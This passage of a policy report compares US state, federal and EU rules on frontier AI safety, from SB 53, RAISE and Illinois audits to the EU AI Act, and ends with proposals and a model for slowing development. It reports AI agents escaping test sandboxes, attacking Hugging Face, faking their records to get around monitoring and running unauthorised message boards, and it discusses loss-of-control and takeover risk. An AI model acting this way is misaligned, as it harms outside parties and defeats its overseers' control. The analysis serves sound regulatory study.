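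SB 53 does not require a developer to show that a model is safe, get permission before releasing it, hold it back if the risk is high, or undergo an independent audit. Unlike European law, it also does not require the developer to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The state can check compliance without knowing how dangerous a model is, because most of the evidence is on the company's website.

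It does improve on voluntary promises, because a developer that breaks its own published framework breaks the law. But the developer can change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause would have been lawful under those terms. The penalty also gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, since vague commitments are harder to break.

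The law's reporting duty has large gaps too. Developers normally have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but under late amendments, several kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model, the law doesn't require the developer to report the theft unless it leads to death or injury. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

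The break-in at Hugging Face, in which nobody was injured, is a harder case. It would count if a model had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of the agents did fake their records, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the fakes were too small and easily spotted to show a higher risk. METR's findings about hundreds of cooperating agents suggest that the risk had risen. A law meant to give early warning should not leave a case like this open to argument.

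### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar process. As introduced in 2025, it required outside audits and protected whistleblowers. The version that the legislature passed that June still forbade a developer to release a model if releasing it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to SB 53.

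The final act does not ban the release of risky models, and its maximum penalties are $1 million and $3 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act has neither an audit requirement nor whistleblower provisions. But the act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an office to oversee developers. It takes effect in January 2027.

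Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. It "generally tracks" the California and New York laws apart from its audit requirement, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that supporters tried and failed to get audits into the earlier laws.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor, who can see the developer's unredacted documents, reports whether it has "substantially complied" with the act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure. The report must explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

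This is a real check on a company that breaks its promises. But the auditor compares the company's conduct with rules it largely wrote itself. If the framework permits the release of a model with a 1 in 100 chance of helping to cause a catastrophe, and the company followed its procedures, the auditor can certify that it complied. Under SB 1047, an auditor would also have checked compliance with the ban on unreasonable risk, which would have been hard to do without judging the risk.

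The company can redact the auditor's report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and the act entitles the attorney general only to the redacted version. SB 1047 would have given California's attorney general the full report on request. Penalties in Illinois match New York's, so the maximum for a first violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, with revenue just over $500 million.

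### California's laws for auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills about the auditors themselves. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to set out by 2028 how auditors can apply for official recognition as "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). No developer has to hire one, and recognizing an auditor does not mean the state endorses any model. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, presented it as a landmark in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but its provisions are more modest.

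An audit could still help a developer in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives companies a reason to pay for audits voluntarily, but also to prefer a lenient auditor, so the rules on recognition matter. The agency must plan for suspending auditors who misrepresent their findings or have conflicts of interest.

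The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers, and each report must include a signed statement that the auditor followed the law's rules, according to the legislature's summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it.

| Law | Must a large developer hire an auditor? | What the auditor certifies |
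|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, every year from 2026 | The results of an audit against the bill's safety duties, including the ban on unreasonable risk |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | Nothing |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The results of an audit of whether the developer followed the act's rules and its own framework |
| California's SB 813 | No | Nothing specific; the state recognises the auditor's expertise |
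| California's AB 1405 | No | That the audit itself followed the act's rules |

Rules about money and jobs will not make auditors fully independent, because auditors also need access and computing power. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to an article on *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. METR used a model from the same family as the agents it was investigating, and still published unflattering findings. A less confident auditor might worry about getting the credits next time.

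### One model under each law

Suppose a large developer has a new model that refuses to help with biological weapons in ordinary use. When the company's biologists test a version without safeguards, they cannot rule out that it would help a small group make a weapon capable of killing thousands. Something similar happened in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for help with such weapons, and released it with stricter safeguards.

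| Law | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 text | Have reasonable assurance that its safeguards will prevent an unreasonable risk |
| SB 1047, as passed | Take reasonable care over safeguards, and keep the model back if an unreasonable risk remains |
| SB 53 | Follow its own framework and publish a summary of its risk assessment |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Keep the model back if release would create an unreasonable risk |
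| RAISE Act, final version | Much the same as under SB 53 |
| SB 315, from 2028 | Much the same as under SB 53, and undergo an annual audit |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing, unless it chooses to hire an auditor |

Under the June text of SB 1047, the test result alone would have kept the developer from using the easier of the two routes, showing that the model had no hazardous capability. The developer would have had to rely on its safeguards instead. If its evidence was that experts had tried for a week to break them and failed, a judge might have found that insufficient.

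As passed, the bill would have let the developer argue that a week was normal in the industry. The developer would still have had to decide whether the remaining risk was unreasonable and, within 30 days of release, send the attorney general a signed statement assessing how its protocol might fail. An official who disagreed could have asked a court to block the model.

Under SB 53, the company's framework determines what happens next. If the framework requires a particular safeguard for such a model, the company has to use that safeguard or change the framework. If it only requires senior staff to weigh the risks and benefits, they can do so and release the model the same day. The published summary may leave out the most worrying details, since the law allows redactions for public safety, some of which would be justified in this case. The final RAISE Act leads to much the same result.

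In Illinois, an auditor would later check whether the senior staff had weighed the risks as the framework required. By then the model might have been on the market for most of a year. The auditor could report a skipped step, and the state could seek a penalty, but neither could order the company to withdraw the model solely because it was dangerous.

The laws would differ even more if the company kept the model for its own researchers. SB 1047 would have forbidden most of this internal use if the risk was unreasonable. The Illinois law requires a confidential summary of the risk, normally every three months.

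None of the current laws would stop the release. A victim's family could still sue for negligence under ordinary law, and the company would then have to defend its level of care. SB 1047 would have let the state challenge that level of care before anyone died.

### Federal alternatives

Congress could override these laws or add to them, but had done neither by early December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In return, the largest developers would have faced audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

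Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a group of 203 state lawmakers objected that technology companies would use the suspension to attack state laws in court. It also describes a Utah disclosure bill, with safety plans and incident reports, that died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Even bills that would not block a release can therefore meet strong resistance.

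In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed to let stricter state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That change would probably preserve the Illinois audit requirement. It might also lead to disputes over which law is stricter, for instance if a state gave developers more time to report incidents but required them to report more kinds.

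At a December debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), the head of a technology trade group argued that companies need one consistent national standard, while a privacy advocate wanted Congress to copy the strongest state protections. Democrats won both houses in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds it unclear what they will do about AI. Bills the outgoing Congress has not passed lapse in early January, so the FRONTIER Act would have to be reintroduced. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 and Senator Maria Cantwell's October outline had not become law either.

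The White House has preferred a voluntary approach. In September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It goes further than SB 53 by including auditors, but companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

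## The European Union's test of acceptable risk

Unlike the American state laws, the European Union's AI Act makes developers judge whether the residual risk from their systems is acceptable. The Act, which has taken effect in stages since 2024, does not guarantee zero risk or define "acceptable" with a number. But since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to take a general-purpose model off the European market.

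### What the Act requires

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include recruitment, credit-scoring and policing systems, and safety components in products such as lifts. The company that puts a high-risk system on the market, called the provider, must reduce the risks until the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable", according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. It must design out risks as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and give users information and sometimes training.

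Article 9 doesn't specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable, but the provider runs the process, so the provider judges first. The Commission's draft covered "any" residual risk. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the draft unworkable and recommended a test of reasonableness that weighs costs against benefits. Legislators changed "any" to "relevant" but did not add "reasonable" to the sentence.

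The omission could matter. Suppose that software for reading scans misses 200 tumours a year, and that another €50 million of work would cut this to 199. The work is technically feasible, so under a strict reading of the Act the provider might have to do it. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act to the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This would let the provider stop once further safety costs far more than it is worth, so 200 missed tumours might be acceptable.

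Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks (risks of large-scale harm), report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The test of acceptable risk for these models comes from a voluntary code of practice, not from Article 55, which doesn't use the word "acceptable".

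### How a developer decides under the Code

The Commission appointed independent experts to draft the Code's Safety and Security chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) begins with the aims of improving the EU's internal market and promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI, so its stated purpose is wider than safety. Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Those who have not must show another way that they comply with the Act.

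A signatory first identifies the risks. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and look for others. It then analyses each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and severe that harm would be. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also requires independent evaluators to test the model, unless it is "similarly safe" to another model that already complies or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

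Next, the signatory compares the results with tiers that it set beforehand. These must be measurable and based on what the model can do, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. For cyberattacks, a developer might write the following tiers (the figures are invented):

| Tier | Simulated company networks the model can break into | The developer's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 20% | Release |
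| 2 | 20% to 60% | Release with filters that block requests for attacks |
| 3 | Over 60% | Hold the model back until stronger safeguards pass a test |

Suppose the model breaks into 106 of 200 networks, or 53%. The Code requires a safety margin. The developer adds 10 points, because chance alone could move a score based on 200 networks by about 7 points in either direction, and attackers may get more out of the model than the testers did. This puts the model at 63%, in the top tier.

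Under Commitment 4 of the Code (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), the developer may now go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. At 63% they are not, so it must either add safeguards and repeat the assessment or withhold the model.

A rival whose top tier starts at 80% could release the same model, with filters, the same day. It would also be following the Code if it could justify that limit, because the Code lets each company set its own figures. The template safety framework that METR (2025) released for companies to adapt has a section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but METR could not fill in a limit because the law does not set one.

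### What the Commission can do if it disagrees

Around the time they release each model, signatories send a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They do not have to wait for approval. If the office has doubts, it prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", and the Commission promises more of these in its account of its powers.

If talks with the company fail, the office can demand documents, and refusing to provide them can itself lead to a fine (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It can also test the model or interview the company's staff (AP, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, 2026). It can then require safeguards, or make the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR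 Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than any of the American state laws allows.

These powers are strong, but officials would find it difficult to use them over a disputed tier. If they thought the rival's 80% limit was too high, they could not cite a lower one in the Act. They would have to show that the company had failed to assess and mitigate the risk properly, or use their own tests to establish a serious and substantiated concern about that risk. The company could then challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

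Much therefore depends on whether the office can produce better evidence than the developer. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the Commission was adding 38 to the office as a whole.

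The office can also consult a panel of 60 outside scientists, who can alert it to systemic risks. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Marius Hobbhahn among them. He runs Apollo Research, which OpenAI has engaged as an assessor. Members serve in a personal capacity and declare their interests, but his two roles suggest that few people have the necessary skills.

### Enforcement from August to December 2026

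The Commission already knew about the summer's break-ins when its powers began. OpenAI and Anthropic had told it about their incidents before making them public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents developers in their dealings with the office and is probably the better source. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs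 pratiques de sécurité* that these went to leading developers, but did not name them. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

The copyright requests made the first round of enforcement broader than Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology had feared. In Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), she worried that enforcement would be "headline-driven" and would focus on cyberattacks and loss of control at the expense of fundamental rights. Copyright is only a small part of her concern, however.

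On 9 October Virkkunen called a special meeting of the scientific panel about models that had escaped control. Five days later, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's summary in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin's outlet had not verified the report. The requests cover the same subjects as the August requests, so they may not have been a second round.

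The investigation has raised the question of whether the Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both companies' agents were being tested when they broke out, so some lawyers conclude that the Commission has no case. A Commission official replied in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the office will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

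That reading would let the Commission punish a company after its model escapes a sandbox. But if the rules start to apply only when the sandbox fails, the Commission probably couldn't require a better one beforehand. The Code helps a little, because signatories also promise to assess risk during development. The rules are even harder to apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research, because it may never come onto the market.

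The public record since then consists mainly of guidance and meetings. On 28 October the Commission published a report on who inside a company should be responsible for risk. On 16 November the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The scientific panel met again a week later (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

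On 2 December, a ban took effect on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. The Commission sent Apple, Google and Meta questions about "nudification" apps the same day, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports. By then the Commission had not announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a market restriction against any developer of a general-purpose model.

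Even the ban does not require zero risk. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), it covers a general-purpose image tool only if the tool can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A provider with such safeguards does not break the law each time a user gets around them.

### What the Omnibus postponed

The duties on high-risk systems, including Article 9, have not started. Most were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force six days before that date, postponed them:

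| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under EU safety law, such as medical devices and toys, and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), legislators delayed other duties because the technical standards that should tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that should check compliance. These are fair reasons, because a provider without a standard has little guidance in deciding what is acceptable. But the new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

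Nobody can judge whether Article 9 works before December 2027, when its duty to reduce residual risk starts to apply to recruitment software. The number of scandals such software causes earlier in 2027 will not show whether the duty is effective.

The evidence will be messy even after that, because a system already on the market stays outside the rules unless its maker significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception. Anyone counting harms in 2028 will have to separate old systems from new ones. Companies also have a reason to sell early and then leave the design alone, which could discourage some of the improvements the law is meant to bring about.

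### Criticisms and replies

A developer that writes the tiers, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model passed is judging its own work. CSET replies that setting the tiers in advance keeps the company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. This does constrain a company under commercial pressure to release a finished model. The constraint is weaker over a year or two, because the company can revise its framework between models, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

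Another reply is that some people inside the company should own the risk and others should check it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Separating them should catch honest mistakes, but it will do less when the whole company wants a lenient risk tier. To address that, the Commission would have to be willing to test a model itself and publicly disagree with the company, which it has not yet done.

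The lack of a common number makes such disagreements harder to settle. The Code's preamble describes how best to make these models safe as a still-evolving scientific problem. That seems right, and a figure borrowed from nuclear power would have looked more precise than any measurement anyone could make. Still, the AI Office receives the signatories' frameworks and could publish how much their tiers differ. If one company stops at 60% and another at 80% on similar tests, the second should have to explain why.

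For reporting purposes, the Act defines a serious incident narrowly, as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Near misses do not count. The Code also requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, normally within five days. The Hugging Face attack probably qualifies, but the unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's agents had used since May probably do not, even though they were the better warning. Both companies reported their July incidents early, but in at least one case an outside company had already been attacked.

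The last complaint is that Europeans may get worse AI, or get it later. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it thought went far beyond the Act. The Commission presents the Code as a simpler and more predictable way to comply. The drafters add on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the safety chapter concerns only providers of the most advanced models, so it should not burden a small European start-up. For the providers it does cover, the paperwork probably costs little compared with training. A delay could cost more, but there is little evidence so far of how much delay the safety rules cause. Meta withheld some models from Europe in 2024, before these duties applied, and blamed unpredictable regulation more generally.

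The objection applies more strongly to the Commission's strongest sanction, withdrawing a model. If officials withdrew a model that was very good at cyberattacks, European banks and hospitals could no longer use it to find their own weaknesses, while attackers elsewhere could still use it against them. A partial restriction might avoid this. For example, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, one of its most capable models, so the agency could study it without a public release.

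## Proposals to slow frontier development within one country

The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but it cannot make the developer spend longer on the next one. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to prepare to slow development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A day later the letter had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

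Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for help building the tools for a slowdown, in case one becomes necessary. Reece (2026) quotes a sentence calling this "the option to buy time". The letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The employees turned to the government because they think no company can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

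Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the letter, and in September he went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must now improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

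Amodei thinks the pause some people called for in 2023 would have achieved little. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or hack anything, so studying them would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators.

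Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, both backed Amodei, but Musk seems to have meant something different. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that did this could still use its newest models to build the next ones, which is the process Amodei wants to slow.

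### Four ways to slow a company down

Neither the letter nor Amodei's essay specified what a law would require. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published a week after the letter, offered four options. Its figures are examples for discussion.

| Option | Example | What an inspector would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves customers | That nobody uses compute to train or improve models |
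| Compute floors | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company uses its compute, and whether it published the safety work |
| Lag on research models | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Which models the researchers use |
| Risk ceiling | At most a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per company per month | The risk itself |

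If dangerous capabilities are close, the AI Futures Project would start with a pause, because a pause needs the least preparation. It would then move to either the floors or the lag, and eventually to the ceiling.

Compute floors for safety research are hard to enforce because safety and capability research overlap so much that an inspector often could not tell them apart. The company would therefore have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety compute. If it secretly used those chips to improve its models, every competitor would share the benefit of work it had paid for. However, the company may keep its best methods out of any experiment it has to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project suggests starting at 5% and raising the floor once the arrangement works.

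The lag might appeal to sceptics, because a company loses little by using last year's model for AI research if AI does little to speed that research up. The lag would slow development most if AI speeds research up a great deal, which is the situation that worries Amodei. The public would also often have a model before the company's own researchers could use it.

The AI Futures Project considers a risk ceiling the best option if competent assessors can run it, because it slows a company only when slowing reduces risk. The assessors would face the difficulties of judging safety cases, and Westover later criticised the idea on the same organisation's blog. The example figure is also very high, as the AI Futures Project admits. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would together create a risk of about 30% in a year. The figure comes from a scenario in which full-speed development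 carries a 75% risk of AI takeover and a good ceiling cuts this to about 40%.

### Preparing to slow down, and waiting

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, accepts that AI companies are automating more of their research. It is less sure how much this will speed up progress, and notes that independent tests by the research group Epoch AI had found no acceleration as of August. (METR's finding of a speed-up at Anthropic came later.) IFP would therefore have the government define in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous and at what threshold. The government would intervene only when a company crossed a threshold, by pushing it to move chips and staff to serving customers, building applications or making research safer.

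In the meantime, IFP proposes 23 preparatory measures. They include at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works with companies on testing, and a data centre where inspectors could verify every use of the chips. Most of the measures would be useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless. The same thinking, known as radical optionality, is that a government unsure whether it will have to slow AI should invest heavily in being able to, and hold off on restrictions it may never need.

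This position appeals to anyone unsure about the danger, but it depends on recognising the threshold in time. IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have to decide if capabilities keep growing exponentially. The AI Futures Project worries that a government that plans to act once AI automates coding may change its mind, or may still be arguing about whether that has happened when models pass the next milestone, so it would rather try out a small safety floor now. The two plans share much of next year's work, since both need inspectors, better measurements and ways to verify how companies use their chips.

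### Can a regulator promise both low risk and a short delay?

A country that slows its own companies has to worry about a rival catching up. It would therefore like to promise its citizens that the risk will stay below a ceiling and that no stage of development will arrive more than a year late. Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in the preprint *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* when a regulator can keep both promises.

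The AI Futures Project's scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI beats the top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75% risk that people irreversibly lose control of AI along the way. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the scenario |
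|---|---|---|
| *h* | Monthly hazard from operating the final model, without any safety knowledge | 2.82 |
| *c* | The ceiling on monthly hazard, for three companies together | 0.0492 |
| *S* | Safety knowledge, which multiplies the hazard by *e*^−*S* | Starts at 0 |
| *r* | The fastest *S* can grow per month, with all compute in safety research | 0.236 |
| *a* | The true productivity of safety research, as a multiple of Gan's fitted value | Unknown |
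| *T*₀ | Length of the period at full speed | 18 months |
| *L* | Longest delay allowed | 12 months |

A hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. At 2.82 a month, the catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average.

The final model has to meet the ceiling, so *h* × *e*^−*S* must be no greater than *c*. Rearranging gives

*S* ≥ ln(*h*/*c*).

The final model's hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. Each halving takes ln(2), or about 0.69, units of knowledge, for a total of ln(57), or about 4.05.

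Gan assumes that a month of safety research with the usual 5% of compute removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Putting all the compute into safety research provides 20 times as many chips but only 2.74 times as much learning, because Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated chips and the rest grows with the square root of the number of chips. That gives *r* = 0.236, so each halving takes at least 2.9 months at the fitted productivity and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months.

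If the true productivity is *a* times the fitted value, the task takes at least 17.2/*a* months. The regulator has only *T*₀ + *L* = 30 months, so *a* must be at least 17.2/30, or about 0.57. At half the fitted productivity, the research would take at least 34 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises with any pause, compute floor or schedule.

Even this minimum is too optimistic, because it assumes that every chip goes to safety research for 30 months, leaving none to develop the model. In one plan that Gan considers as a workable alternative, the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then develops its models as it would have, but a year late. By then it has four times as much compute, so it can repeat the original development with an eighth of its chips instead of half and use the rest for safety research.

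The minimum did not include the danger of developing a stronger model. In the scenario, this danger doubles the hazard just before the end, so the plan must halve the hazard once more, which raises the total knowledge required to 4.74. At the fitted productivity, the plan would produce about 6.8, so it works as long as *a* is at least 4.74/6.8, or about 0.69.

| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out | Can it promise both? |
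|---|---|
| Below 0.57 of the fitted value | No, whatever rule it chooses |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Nobody knows. Gan has neither found a plan that works nor shown that none exists |
| 0.69 or more | Yes, by learning first |

At 0.69, the known plan gives customers no AI services for 30 months. It is hard to imagine a government shutting down services for that long when its hospitals and businesses rely on them. If the regulator could rule out anything below the fitted productivity, a plan that takes less from customers would need only 7.5 months of learning. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the value of five years' services, or about half of the value of the first two years.

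A regulator would therefore benefit most from learning how much safety research reduces the hazard. Nobody has measured this, and Amodei's argument about bacteria suggests only that such research reduces the hazard more now than it did in 2023.

### Which promise gives way

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes and quotas as ways to control pollution. A tax fixes the price of each tonne and lets the total vary, while a quota fixes the total and lets the cost vary. A regulator who does not know how expensive it is to cut pollution has to choose whether to leave the total or the cost uncertain.

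Gan finds the same choice in pacing. A risk ceiling fixes the hazard and lets the date vary, whereas a rule about compute fixes the date and lets the risk vary:

| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the risk ceiling | Delay under the compute floors |
|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 12 months | 12 months |
| Half of that | 25 months | 12 months |
| A quarter of that | 52 months | 12 months |

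If safety research turns out to be weak, a government that has set a ceiling on risk will have to let a rival catch up or exceed the ceiling. A government with compute floors will still meet its commitment on dates, but that commitment does not limit how dangerous the models are. Across ten sets of assumptions about how safety research might work, the floors reduce the risk of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points.

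The ceiling also limits total risk less than it seems to. If the hazard stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months, it would add up to 0.0492 × 30 = 1.476, and the probability of catastrophe would be 1 − *e*^−1.476, or 77%, even if every company obeyed the law. That is slightly worse than the 75% at full speed. In Gan's simulation of the learn-first plan, the risk is only 8% at the lowest workable productivity and 2% at the fitted value, because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period, which the ceiling does not require.

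To keep the total below 10% with the ceiling alone, the regulator would need a ceiling about 14 times lower. Reaching it would take at least 28 of the 30 months at the fitted productivity, leaving almost no spare time if the research went worse than expected. Gan's suggested cap on the total hazard would at least apply to what people care about, but time would be just as short.

### When slowing down adds to the danger

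Some of the hazard comes from each month that a dangerous model is in operation, and some from each advance to a stronger model. Gan assumes that the danger of an advance depends on its size, not its speed. Under that assumption, slower development leaves the hazard from advances unchanged but keeps dangerous models in operation for longer. If a model creates a hazard of 1% a month and the next stage arrives after 12 months instead of 6, the hazard from operating it adds up to 12% instead of 6%.

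The extra time is worthwhile only if safety research makes good use of it. If research yields nothing, the compute floors raise the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 points. A lag on research models raises it by 16.8, because it adds most of its delay near the end, when the models are most dangerous. (Gan uses a lag of 21 months, so that it causes a full year's delay.)

A one-year pause at the very start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything during it. The early model is fairly harmless, and compute keeps growing while the company waits, so the company later passes through the dangerous stages faster. This benefit depends on a fast advance being no more dangerous than a slow one. If engineers miss more problems when they hurry, the early pause could raise the risk.

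Gan and the AI Futures Project also differ about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time late, when smarter models can help with safety research. In Gan's basic scenario, a year's pause works best at the very beginning, where it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, because early knowledge helps make every later model safer. Starting later is better only if stronger models make safety research much more productive and some early knowledge is also lost. If productivity triples and half the early knowledge is lost, the best time to start is after about nine months, though the gain over starting at once is only three percentage points.

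A regulator could also increase safety research without slowing development by moving chips to it from serving customers. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates that this could cut the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. Over the 18-month period, customers would lose services worth about two months of average use. For a government that fears a rival above all, this may be an easier first step than any of the four options except a small safety floor.

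### How far to trust the numbers

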